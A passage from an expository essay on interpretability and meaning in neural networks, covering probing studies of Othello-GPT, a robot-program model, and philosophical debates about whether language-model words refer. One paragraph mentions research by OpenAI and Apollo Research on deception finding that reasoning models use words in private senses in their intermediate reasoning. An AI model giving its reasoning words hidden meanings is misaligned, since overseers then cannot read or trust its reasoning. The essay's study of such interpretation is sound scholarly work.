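A person who follows a board game from a list of moves has to keep track of the board. A network trained to predict the next move from such lists may do the same, in which case its activations would represent the board position. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested this hypothesis with Othello and found good evidence for it. A year later, other researchers showed that the network represents the board differently from how Li's team had assumed.

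Two people play Othello with black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times but never leaves the board.

Li's network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers. It takes a list of moves such as F4 and F3, each represented by one of 60 symbols, and predicts the next move. Nothing in the input describes a board, the discs' colours, or which squares are next to each other. The main version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned which moves are legal, not which are good. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the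 error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues left out every training game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves.

### Probes for black, white and empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong at least 20.4% of the time in every layer. A nonlinear probe, which has an intermediate layer of its own, was wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer. On an untrained network, neither kind of probe had an error rate below 25%. The researchers concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

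To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and let the network finish its calculation. Suppose a game begins with F4 and F3. Black now has discs on D4, E5 and F4, white has discs on D5, E4 and F3, and black can play C5, D6, E3 or F2. If the disc on D5 were black, C5 and D6 would be illegal and G2 would be legal. So if the network uses the board, changing D5 in its activations should remove C5 and D6 from its predictions and add G2.

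Li and colleagues made 1,000 changes of this kind. After each one, they counted the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed, judged by the changed board. The average was 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. For 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is stronger evidence because the network can't have learned the right moves for these positions from games that contained them.

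### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same network. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was, so that the labels became "mine", "theirs" and "empty". With these labels, a linear probe was wrong only 0.4% of the time. The lowest error rates in the two studies were:

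| Labels | Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | Not tested | 0.4% |

The game that begins with F4 and F3 shows how the two sets of labels are related:

| Square | After F4, white to move | After F3, black to move |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | Black, theirs | Black, mine |
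| D5 | White, mine | White, theirs |
| E4 | Black, theirs | White, theirs |
| E5 | Black, theirs | Black, mine |
| F3 | Empty | White, theirs |
| F4 | Black, theirs | Black, mine |

White's move to F3 traps the disc on E4 and turns it white. It is the only disc already on the board that changes colour, and the only one that stays labelled "theirs".

For an occupied square, let c be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". Then m = ct, so c = mt.

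A linear probe can't compute this product. Suppose the activations contain m and t, and the probe classifies a disc as black whenever wm + vt + b is positive, where w, v and b are fixed numbers. A disc is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1, so w + v + b and −w − v + b must both be positive. Their sum is 2b, so b must be positive. A disc is white in the other two cases, so w − v + b and −w + v + b must both be negative. Their sum is also 2b, so b would have to be negative too, and no choice of w, v and b meets all four conditions.

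Li's nonlinear probe could compute the product itself, which made the network's representation look more complex than it was. The linear probes for black and white probably detected the empty squares and little else. About 47% of squares are occupied on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares, close to the error rates in both studies.

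Nanda and colleagues also simplified the interventions. To change a disc from "theirs" to "mine", they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations in each layer. This left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, 0.02 errors remained.

Li's interventions would have worked whichever way the network coded the board, so they don't show which labels are right. When it is black's turn, changing D5 from white to black is the same as changing it from "theirs" to "mine". Better evidence comes from how the network collects information. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that copy information between positions in a sequence. Nanda and colleagues found some that copy information only from every second move, which in most of a game means the moves of one player.

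Nanda and colleagues blame the first guess on "projecting our preconceptions", but they also doubt that one description is always the natural one. They imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents the squared distance, which is the quantity that appears in Newton's law. For Othello-GPT, there is at least a practical reason to prefer "mine" and "theirs". Each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can extract these labels directly but would need an extra calculation to recover the colours.

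### Separating the model from the probe

A probe can be accurate because it has learned to compute the answer itself. If a network stored only a list of past moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and reconstruct the board from the list. Jin and Rinard (2024) devised a test for this problem in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

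Jin and Rinard trained a language model on 500,000 random programs that control a robot on a grid with obstacles and markers. The programs use five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down. Each program was preceded by five pairs of grids that show the world before and after it runs. Given new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time. The training text never showed the robot's position between instructions. Jin and Rinard trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle at each step, and combined the three accuracies into one score.

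They then changed what the instructions mean, without changing the programs or the model's activations. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In the other, all five instructions get new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, moves the robot forward. Jin and Rinard worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to read those states from the old activations. If the activations contained only a record of the instructions, they argue, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones. The scores for the current step were:

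| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The original meanings scored highest with every probe, so the activations seem to match them best. But the two-layer probe lost only 1.7 points when left and right were swapped, which suggests that a strong probe can compute much of the answer itself. Without the control, the two-layer probe's 82.3% would have looked like better evidence about the model than the linear probe's 63.2%.

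The larger drops in the last column are harder to interpret. Under the original meanings, picking up or putting down a marker doesn't affect anything the probes measure. When all five meanings change, every instruction turns or moves the robot, so the new task would also be harder for a probe that had only a record of the instructions.

Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but the model's input still includes the "after" grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. A stored copy of those grids could help the original probe more than the new one. Jin and Rinard found that the gap between the original and swapped scores generally grew as the model got better at writing correct programs, but a stored copy could explain that too, since only a correct program takes the robot to the position shown. They also didn't intervene on the activations, so the study doesn't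 show that the model uses the robot's position when it writes a program.

The evidence about Othello-GPT is better on both points. Whether a disc is black or white is a nonlinear function of the list of moves, so a linear probe can't compute it from a simple record of which moves have occurred. Since a linear probe can recover "mine" and "theirs" almost perfectly from the network's activations, the network must have done most of the computation. The interventions show that the network uses the result.

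### A board or a collection of rules

Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. This was still true when they checked only the squares that make each move legal. The result suggests that the network does not always compute the board first and then use it to find the legal moves.

Late in a game, the network's representation of the board still affects its predictions. After move 30, changing a disc in the activations left an average of 0.11 errors in the predicted legal moves, compared with 1.99 without the change. The network may also be using a shortcut at this stage, such as checking whether an empty square has the opponent's discs around it, because most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves.

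The network also becomes less reliable as the board fills up. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves reaches 7.1% by move 58. Li's figure of 0.01% counted only top predictions, so the two results are compatible. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify whether an illegal move landed on an occupied square, trapped no discs, or would have been legal for the other player. Cao and colleagues leave the question of whether these distinctions affect the network's predictions to future work.

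Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues argued in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each for a small part of it. For example, one neuron activates after a move that traps certain discs, and its output changes those discs in the network's representation of the board. The researchers thought it more likely that the network has only these separate rules, but couldn't rule out that it also uses one compact method. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes individual neurons by the board patterns that activate them. According to Cao and colleagues, the neurons that check whether a move traps discs are mostly in layers five and six.

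One reply is that even a good solution would need many local rules. An ordinary program can store the rule for trapping discs once and apply it to every square in turn. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many times it can repeat a step, so it needs separate neurons for different squares and directions. A commenter on Lin's post suggested that a collection of local rules may be close to the best this network can do. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which grew out of a bachelor's thesis, gives the flipping rules a common form, in which each rule depends on the number of discs to flip along a line from a given square. A short description can therefore cover many of the rules, even though the network stores them separately.

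A network that uses many local rules can still represent the squares. In Drescher's program, several rules set the same synthetic item, and other schemas could still use it. Similarly, several neurons can update Othello-GPT's state for E4, and later neurons can use that state regardless of which rule set it.

A set of 64 probes can read the whole board even if the network has 64 unrelated codes, one for each square. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) therefore use a probe that treats squares and their states as separate concepts. It builds the direction for "E4 is mine" from one part for E4 and another for "mine", and reuses the "mine" part for every other square. They report that the network's directions do share this structure, so its codes for the squares are not unrelated. Local rules are therefore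 a better argument than unrelated codes against treating the board as a single object, though a shared code still doesn't show that the network treats the position as a whole.

### Testing for a coherent board

Two orders of play can lead to the same position. If a network's predictions depend on the board, it should allow the same continuations after both. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this on two of Li's networks, the main one and one trained on about 110,000 human tournament games.

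One test compared a network trained on random games with one trained on tournament games. It used pairs of openings that led to the same board. For each pair, the network generated 30 continuations after one opening, and the test checked whether it gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the other opening. A single failure gave the pair a score of zero. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1, and the one trained on tournament games scored 0.00. The first network also told different boards apart almost perfectly, while the second missed most of the continuations that should have distinguished them.

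A score of zero may make the tournament network look worse than it is. A move whose probability falls from 1.1% to 0.9% counts as a failure, and a network trained on expert games can be expected to give weak but legal moves a low probability. In another test, which avoids this problem, Vafa and colleagues let each network play out games but replaced some of its moves with random legal ones. When they replaced 10% of the moves, the main network completed 97% of the games without an illegal move, and the tournament network completed only 5%.

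Li's nonlinear probe had an error rate of 9.4% when reading the board from the tournament network, compared with 25% for an untrained network. A probe can therefore be fairly accurate even when the network's predictions break down after an unusual move. For the network trained on random games, however, the 2024 tests support Li's hypothesis.

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello would use the board when learning something new. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, briefly trained a network on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network generalises by board, it should give the same label to two move orders that reach the same position, and it shouldn't consistently give the same label to different positions. Every opening in the test was a reordering of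 the same ten moves, so the network couldn't succeed by relying only on which moves had been played.

Training on Othello games didn't help transformers. A transformer trained on the games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently, where 1 is perfect. A transformer not trained on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. In the four other types of network, training on the games raised the first score but lowered the second.

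Vafa and colleagues then looked for what the networks might be using instead of the board. They found that the networks tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. A network they trained to output the board itself often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. They concluded that the networks recover "enough of" the board to find the next legal moves.

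The low score for keeping boards apart is weaker evidence than it seems. Many boards in the test resemble each other because they come from the same ten moves. A learner that tracked every square correctly would probably give similar boards similar labels, since this is usually a sensible way to generalise, but doing so lowers the score. The other score is stronger evidence, because a transformer that relied on the board should give the same answer for the same board, and training on games didn't make this more likely.

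It is also unclear how closely these networks match Li's. The 2025 study reports the share of legal top predictions as about 90% in one passage and nearly 100% in another, while Li's main network reached 99.99%. The test also measures how readily the board guides new learning, not whether the network uses the board in the original task. A network can use the board to predict moves but rely on something else in its activations when it learns arbitrary labels from a few examples.

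Yuan and Søgaard (2025), who defend the hypothesis, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models' board features were very similar. This makes it unlikely that Li's result was an accident of one network. The similarity doesn't answer Vafa's question, because the models could all represent the squares in the same way and still not use the whole board when they learn a new task.

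### What the squares' states refer to

Othello-GPT learned from random games generated by a program that followed the rules, without access to a physical board. The network's state for E4 can still be wrong, because a researcher can replay the moves to find out what should be on that square without looking at the network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the connection between the network's states and the board explicit with "bridge principles", which include the convention that assigns each move symbol to a square and the rule for updating the board after each move.

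The symbols are necessary because the rules alone don't identify every square. Rotating the board 180 degrees swaps C5 and F4, but the starting position looks the same and every legal game remains legal. As with the residues in modular addition, only a state's links to the input and output symbols show which of the two squares it is for.

Interpreting a state as "mine" instead of "black" changes what it represents about a square, but not which square it represents. "Mine" works like the word "today", which refers to a different date each day. The same direction in the activations indicates a black disc on black's turn and a white disc on white's turn. An interpreter who expected that direction to always refer to one colour would conclude that the network represented discs as changing colour between turns when they hadn't.

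There is strong evidence that the network has internal states that stand for individual squares. Linear probes can read whether a square is empty or whose disc is on it, and changing the network's representation of a square changes its predicted moves in line with the rules of Othello. The network must also combine information about several squares. In the game that begins with F4 and F3, for example, G2 becomes legal after the change to D5 only because white has discs on F3 and E4. But legality depends on lines of discs, so a network can predict legal moves without any state that stands for the whole position.

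Working out which player has more discs requires the whole board. Vafa and colleagues included this among the new tasks in their 2025 study, and found that networks that scored higher on generalising by board also learned such tasks better. A researcher who has read all 64 squares correctly from Othello-GPT can therefore predict how its legal moves will change when she edits a disc, but she can't assume that it will use those squares if she retrains it to count discs.

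## Words in language models trained on text

Each of Othello-GPT's move symbols names a square, and a researcher who replays the moves can check what should be on it. A language model trained only on text learns from passages about bears, treaties and rocks but never encounters them. Researchers disagree about whether its words can still mean something. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey thought text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

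People in this dispute often confuse what a model's output words mean with what its internal states mean, but either can be meaningful without the other. A photocopier produces pages of meaningful words, but nothing inside it stands for what the words are about. If someone scrambled the labels on Othello-GPT's outputs, nobody could read its moves, but its internal states would still track the squares.

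### The octopus test

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that text alone can't teach a model meaning. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually it starts answering the messages. It can manage small talk, but when one of the islanders asks for help against a bear, it fails because it has never had access to the things the words refer to.

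It would also fail if it had to pick a coconut out of a pile of objects. It may have learned that "coconut" often occurs near "tree", but it can't connect either word with an object. Fodor similarly objected that question-answering programs translate symbols into other symbols, which never connects them with things.

Bender and Koller predicted that questions such as how to build a coconut catapult would expose such a system. But in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models often answer questions like this plausibly. They therefore discuss a version in which the islanders might never notice the octopus. This leaves the claim that its messages would have only the meaning the islanders read into them, however good its answers were.

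Training a language model on pictures as well as text would not obviously connect its words to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model that links its vector for "dog" (the list of numbers it uses for the word) to a vector for a photograph has connected one representation with another. This link doesn't explain what connects either representation with dogs.

### Meaning from conceptual role

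The octopus test assumes that a word's meaning depends on what it refers to. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject this assumption. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine is possible. San Francisco has no king, but people can reason that one would presumably live in the Presidio, a grand former army post in the city.

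These examples have no referent, but some of Piantadosi and Hill's other examples are different. The word "treaty" has an abstract referent, since a treaty remains valid if someone burns the paper. They also list "justice" among the words with no discernible referent, though philosophers disagree about whether it has one.

Their best example is "postage stamp". A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, track them entirely online, or print some larger than a house. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so knowing the word can't consist of knowing what it applies to. People know roughly that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will arrive. When credit cards became a way of paying, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. On this view, a word's meaning is its conceptual role, which helps determine its referents.

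Many of these examples depend on other words that have referents. "Aphid-sized accordion", another phrase on their list, makes sense to people who know what aphids and accordions are. So a word can be meaningful without a referent if other words in its language have them. It doesn't follow that a vocabulary could be meaningful if none of its words had referents, which is supposed to be the octopus's situation. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that it could. They treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, and they accept that the octopus lacks other aspects too, such as knowing what a coconut looks like.

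If meaning lies in the relations between a model's internal states, researchers have to examine those relations to find out what the model means. They can't determine this from its training data, architecture or training objective alone.

In an experiment described by Van Duijn and colleagues, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020, a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north" in a grid written out as text. The model then applied other direction words correctly. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. The model therefore seems to have learned how the directions relate to each other and used the examples to work out how the whole set was oriented. Without the examples, a rotated compass would fit those relations as well as the usual one, just as several relabellings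 fit the same facts of modular addition.

Other results show incomplete conceptual roles. Some models could name a celebrity's parent but could not name the celebrity when given the parent. They had no difficulty when the fact was in the prompt. So the models could connect "parent of" with "child of" when processing a sentence, but didn't reliably do so for facts stored in training. A researcher who tested only one of these cases would get the wrong idea of what role the words play.

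### Reference inherited from other speakers

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen accept that reference matters, but deny that a speaker needs contact with the referent. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) retells Mandelkern and Linzen's argument before rejecting it. In the example, Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of Peano before, and her only belief about him is false, because Gödel proved it. But when she repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, so the name must refer to him when she uses it. It does because she picked it up from people who use it to refer to him.

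A language model learns "Peano" from the same people. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that its training text contains "forms with particular histories of meaningful use" and that these histories are enough for the model's words to refer. LUNAR's `RB` referred to rubidium for a similar reason.

This account applies to output words. It would allow "Peano" to refer to Peano even if no activation in the model carried any information about him. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) argues that accounts of this kind are too permissive. It objects that if a causal connection with human text were enough for understanding, a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would understand language. The objection works against a theory of understanding but is weaker against a theory of what words refer to, because a word can refer to something even if whatever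 produced it understands nothing, as when a photocopier reproduces the name "Peano".

It is harder to explain how whole sentences inherit their meaning when no human has written them. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald begin with a program that draws single words at random from human text. Each word it outputs is a copy and keeps its meaning. But if the program happened to output "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they would call the sentence meaningless because the words came together by accident, like sand blown by the wind into the shape of a sentence.

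A different program replaces the name in a human-written sentence. It might output "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but still meaningful because the program reliably preserves the original sentence's structure. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models preserve a more general property they call intelligibility. A model trained on text people can understand produces text they can understand, but it would produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish.

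Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for this account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe the person's life. It invented the name "Marion Starlight" for someone who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. No one had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited that reference from the training text. In their other example, a model draws a picture with keyboard characters and then names its parts. Neither the names nor the parts existed beforehand.

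Lederman and Mahowald consider whether people could supply the reference in some other way. The person who wrote the prompt may have intended the new name to refer to whoever the text describes, but a random process could have produced the same prompt. The reader may supply the reference, but a reader can also find meaning in marks made by the wind. They reject explanations based on human feedback or the developers' intentions because models with a different history would produce equally meaningful text. A simple solution would be that the model itself has beliefs and intentions. They say interpretationists could accept this, since these philosophers hold that a system has such attitudes whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well enough.

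The Robespierre example also shows why internal states matter. Louis de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died in the same round of executions. The remark about paranoia points to Robespierre, but much of the description fits all three, so the text alone might not determine the referent. A researcher could look for more evidence by checking whether the activations that the model uses for Robespierre under his own name also occur when it writes about Marion Starlight, and whether changing them changes the biography. A positive result would be a good reason to say that the new name stands for Robespierre, without deciding whether the model has intentions.

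### Functions that training gives to internal states

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if a language model's internal states refer to things in the world, then the words those states produce get their meaning from the states, not from readers.

They use a version of teleosemantics, on which an internal state must carry information about what it represents and must have acquired the function of doing so. They consider the first condition easy to account for. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. A language model similarly gets its information from others, through text.

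It is harder to show that a model's states have functions that concern the world. Its basic training rewards it only for predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), so their function might be only to track patterns in text. Coelho Mollo and Millière give two reasons to think that some states do have functions that concern the world.

One hypothetical example comes from the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In it, judges read pairs of answers and mark the more truthful one in each. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. An internal state that tracks the facts helps produce the preferred answers, and training keeps it for that reason. The state can then be wrong, for example if it leads the model to answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

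However, judges can only reward answers they believe. If they all thought that Sydney was the capital, training would favour a state that produced "Sydney". So the state's function might be to track the facts, or to track what the judges accept. These coincide except where the judges are mistaken, just as the small dark moving things a frog sees are usually flies. If the developers corrected the judges' labels whenever they discovered a mistake, that would support saying that the function is to track the facts, but the model's activations would not show that they had done so.

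The other reason concerns the basic training itself. People can describe one situation in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT, but they expect basic training to produce states that track situations only in limited domains, because Othello has fixed rules and definite positions, which ordinary text mostly lacks.

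Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory makes a network's history essential to whether its states represent anything. Suppose someone fills an untrained network with random numbers and, by chance, gets exactly the numbers of a trained model. The two networks would give the same answers, but they say the random network's states would represent nothing, as in the story of Swampman.

Søgaard finds a similar consequence absurd. Suppose a model is already so good at conversation that chatbot training changes none of its numbers. If only chatbots' words refer, its words begin to refer even though the model hasn't changed. If people shared copies of both versions online, identical files would differ in whether their words referred to anything. This objection is less damaging to Coelho Mollo and Millière than he suggests, because they also allow basic training to establish reference. It is also not unusual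 for identical things to differ because of their history, as a perfectly forged banknote differs from a real one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's view conflicts with that of Piantadosi and Hill, who hold that researchers can't tell what a model means from its training data and must examine its internal states. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, examining the states isn't enough either, because two models with identical states could represent different things. An interpreter would also need the training record.

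### The case that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all of these replies as accounts of the meaning of output words. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions and beliefs, and that language models lack intentions and beliefs of the right kind.

Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, and they naturally take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

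A speaker's intentions also help determine what a sentence means when none of its words are ambiguous. If Sita says that Malik, who is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, is quite tall, she is right only if she means tall for a boy his age. The argument extends to all words, because any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages. To use a word with its English meaning, a speaker has to be following the conventions of English. Sita needn't think about conventions, or even have the concept of one. It is enough that she has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat and that one of them led her to speak.

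On this view, Mandelkern and Linzen's reply doesn't remove the need for intentions. The philosopher Saul Kripke, whose work inspired the reply, held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and decided to give it to his pet aardvark, his use of the name for the aardvark would not refer to the emperor.

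Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack such intentions because training rewards only the prediction of tokens, many of which aren't whole words. The same type of network can learn from brain scans or sequences of amino acids, and they see no way for it to encode that its data are language. They also say that a model has one vector for "bat", whether the sentence is about the animal or a baseball bat.

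This last claim is true only at the start of the calculation. A transformer begins with the same vector for every occurrence of a token, but each layer then adds information from the surrounding text. The activations at "bat" will therefore differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket, and could distinguish the two senses. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita's intention consists in which of her concepts caused her to speak. Researchers can look for a comparable difference in a model by changing the activations that distinguish the two kinds of bat and observing what it writes next. Finding one wouldn't show that the model has Sita's concepts, since someone would still have to explain why those states are about bats.

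Their reply to conceptual-role semantics is harder to answer. It uses the word "and", for which that theory works best. A model might follow the rules for "and" perfectly, but an electronic component called an AND gate has the same structure:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Low voltage | Low voltage | Low voltage |
| Low voltage | High voltage | Low voltage |
| High voltage | Low voltage | Low voltage |
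| High voltage | High voltage | High voltage |

The gate's output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes "and". If high voltage stands for "false", the same gate computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false. The voltages may also stand for nothing and merely switch a lamp on and off. What the gate computes therefore depends on how people interpret the voltages. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that "and" in a model's output means conjunction only if the phrases on either side of it already express something that can be true or false.

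This shows that structure is not enough, but it doesn't show that the outputs are meaningless. To show that, Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on their earlier argument that a model's sentences express nothing. If the sentences get their content from the history of the words, or from states that training selected for tracking facts, then "and" has something to connect. Training that rewards true answers would also give a reason to label the states that lead a model to assert a sentence "true" rather than "false". The gate's table can't provide such a reason.

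Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why people learn so much from text that they think means nothing. They compare it to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. A reader can pretend that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, which gives it what they call "ersatz" meaning. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, readers take "bat" to mean the animal because only that reading is relevant and likely to be true. This explains how readers choose an interpretation. But an ant's trail would hardly ever be a true and relevant answer to a question, and a language model's output often is, so something about the model's connection with the world has to explain the difference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that statistical patterns in human text are enough to explain it.

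Even if they are right about output words, some internal states could still represent things. Cells in the visual cortex respond to edges and can misrepresent them, as in optical illusions, though the cells don't intend anything. Othello-GPT, like a language model, receives only arbitrary token numbers, yet it developed internal states for the squares of a board. Someone interpreting a model can therefore ask what a feature represents without first deciding whether the model means anything by its words.

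### From bilingual dictionaries to reference

Søgaard argues for a more favourable conclusion, that the models' representations must support reference as well. Programs can build a bilingual dictionary from separate texts in two languages, without any translations to learn from. He reasons that this would be impossible if models learned only grammar and the relations between words.

The method depends on the distances between word vectors. In the following example, with invented numbers, a researcher knows the English words but not the foreign ones:

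| English pair | Distance | Foreign pair | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 2 | Y, Z | 2 |
| dog, apple | 6 | X, Y | 6 |
| wolf, apple | 7 | X, Z | 7 |

Y and Z must be "dog" and "wolf" in some order, because only that pair is 2 apart. X is therefore "apple". Y is 6 from X, as "dog" is from "apple", so Y is "dog" and Z is "wolf". If "dog" and "wolf" had been equally far from "apple", the distances would not have shown which was which. For whole vocabularies, the distances in two languages match only roughly. One early solution was to train a network to transform the vectors of one language until a second network could no longer distinguish them from the vectors of the other language.

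The example uses only relations between words. French and English speakers live in similar surroundings and say similar things about dogs and apples, so their words have similar conceptual roles, and a program can match those roles without any connection to dogs or apples. The premise that a program couldn't extract a dictionary without such a connection therefore seems false. Piantadosi and Hill cite the same kind of result as evidence for conceptual role.

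Søgaard's better evidence comes from comparing language models with models trained on images. The two kinds of model also arrange their vectors similarly, although they learned from different data for different tasks. An image model's states depend on photographs, so the similarity suggests that relations between words partly reflect how things look. Søgaard claims evidence only for "weak" reference, a connection with some other representation of the world, and not for "strong" reference, a connection with the world itself. But matching words with images required a small number of known pairs, and those pairs may supply the connection, as the few examples of direction words did for GPT-3.

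An older objection, from the mathematician Max Newman in 1928, is that a match in structure is trivial, because given enough objects of any kind, someone can always define relations between them that fit the structure. Søgaard replies that relations in a language model aren't a matter of choice, because the similarity between two vectors has a fixed measure, based on the angle between them. This is a good answer when the language model is compared with an image model, which also has a fixed measure. It doesn't help with strong reference, because someone still has to decide which of the many similarities between actual dogs and wolves count.

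Dictionary extraction shows that the relations between words are irregular enough for a program to identify many words by their position alone. The residues 1 and 3 cannot be told apart this way in modular addition, and the AND gate's two voltages can exchange roles. This irregularity also bears on another argument by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model would learn the same numbers from them. But if "dog" meant cat in this language, people would still write that dogs bark, so "bark" would have to mean meow, and thousands of other words would have to change to match. Such a reinterpretation may be possible in principle, but it is much harder to construct than a second reading of a gate, and only something outside the text could rule it out.

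A matching dictionary also doesn't show that the model uses the structure it reveals, because a researcher's program does the matching. Søgaard cites studies in which models whose vectors matched other representations more closely also performed better, but this is a correlation, and intervening on the vectors would give stronger evidence. He concludes that different words get their reference in different ways, with colour words relying more on structure and proper names more on the chain of people who used them. This is plausible because the arrangement of colour words constrains what each can mean, while little in the relations between "Peano" and other words would reveal an error as basic as Lucy's.

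### Familiar words in unfamiliar senses

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that reasoning models use some words in non-standard senses in the intermediate text they write before answering. Inherited reference is a poor guide to such words, because the history of the English word points to its ordinary sense, and the model may have given it a new one, like the person in Kripke's example who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon". An interpreter has to rely mainly on how the model uses the word. Suppose a model writes "fog" whenever its instructions are unclear, and then asks the user a question. The word might mean that the instructions are unclear, or that it is time to ask. To find out which, a researcher could give the model unclear instructions when there is no user to ask, or replace "fog" with each paraphrase and see which one leaves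 the rest of the reasoning unchanged. If deleting the word never makes any difference, it may have no sense.

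## Useful features that people have no name for

When a language model uses "fog" in a private sense, an interpreter has a word to investigate, but most features inside a network have no word attached. Researchers have searched image classifiers and a chess program for useful features that people don't recognise. In both cases, they tested a finding by trying to teach it to a new network or to a grandmaster.

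### Cats labelled as deer

Someone who can inspect an image classifier can change the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that nobody notices, and the classifier will confidently label it "deer". The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the alteration adds something that really does help to identify deer, although people can't see it. Many researchers had treated such errors as aberrations, caused for instance by overfitting.

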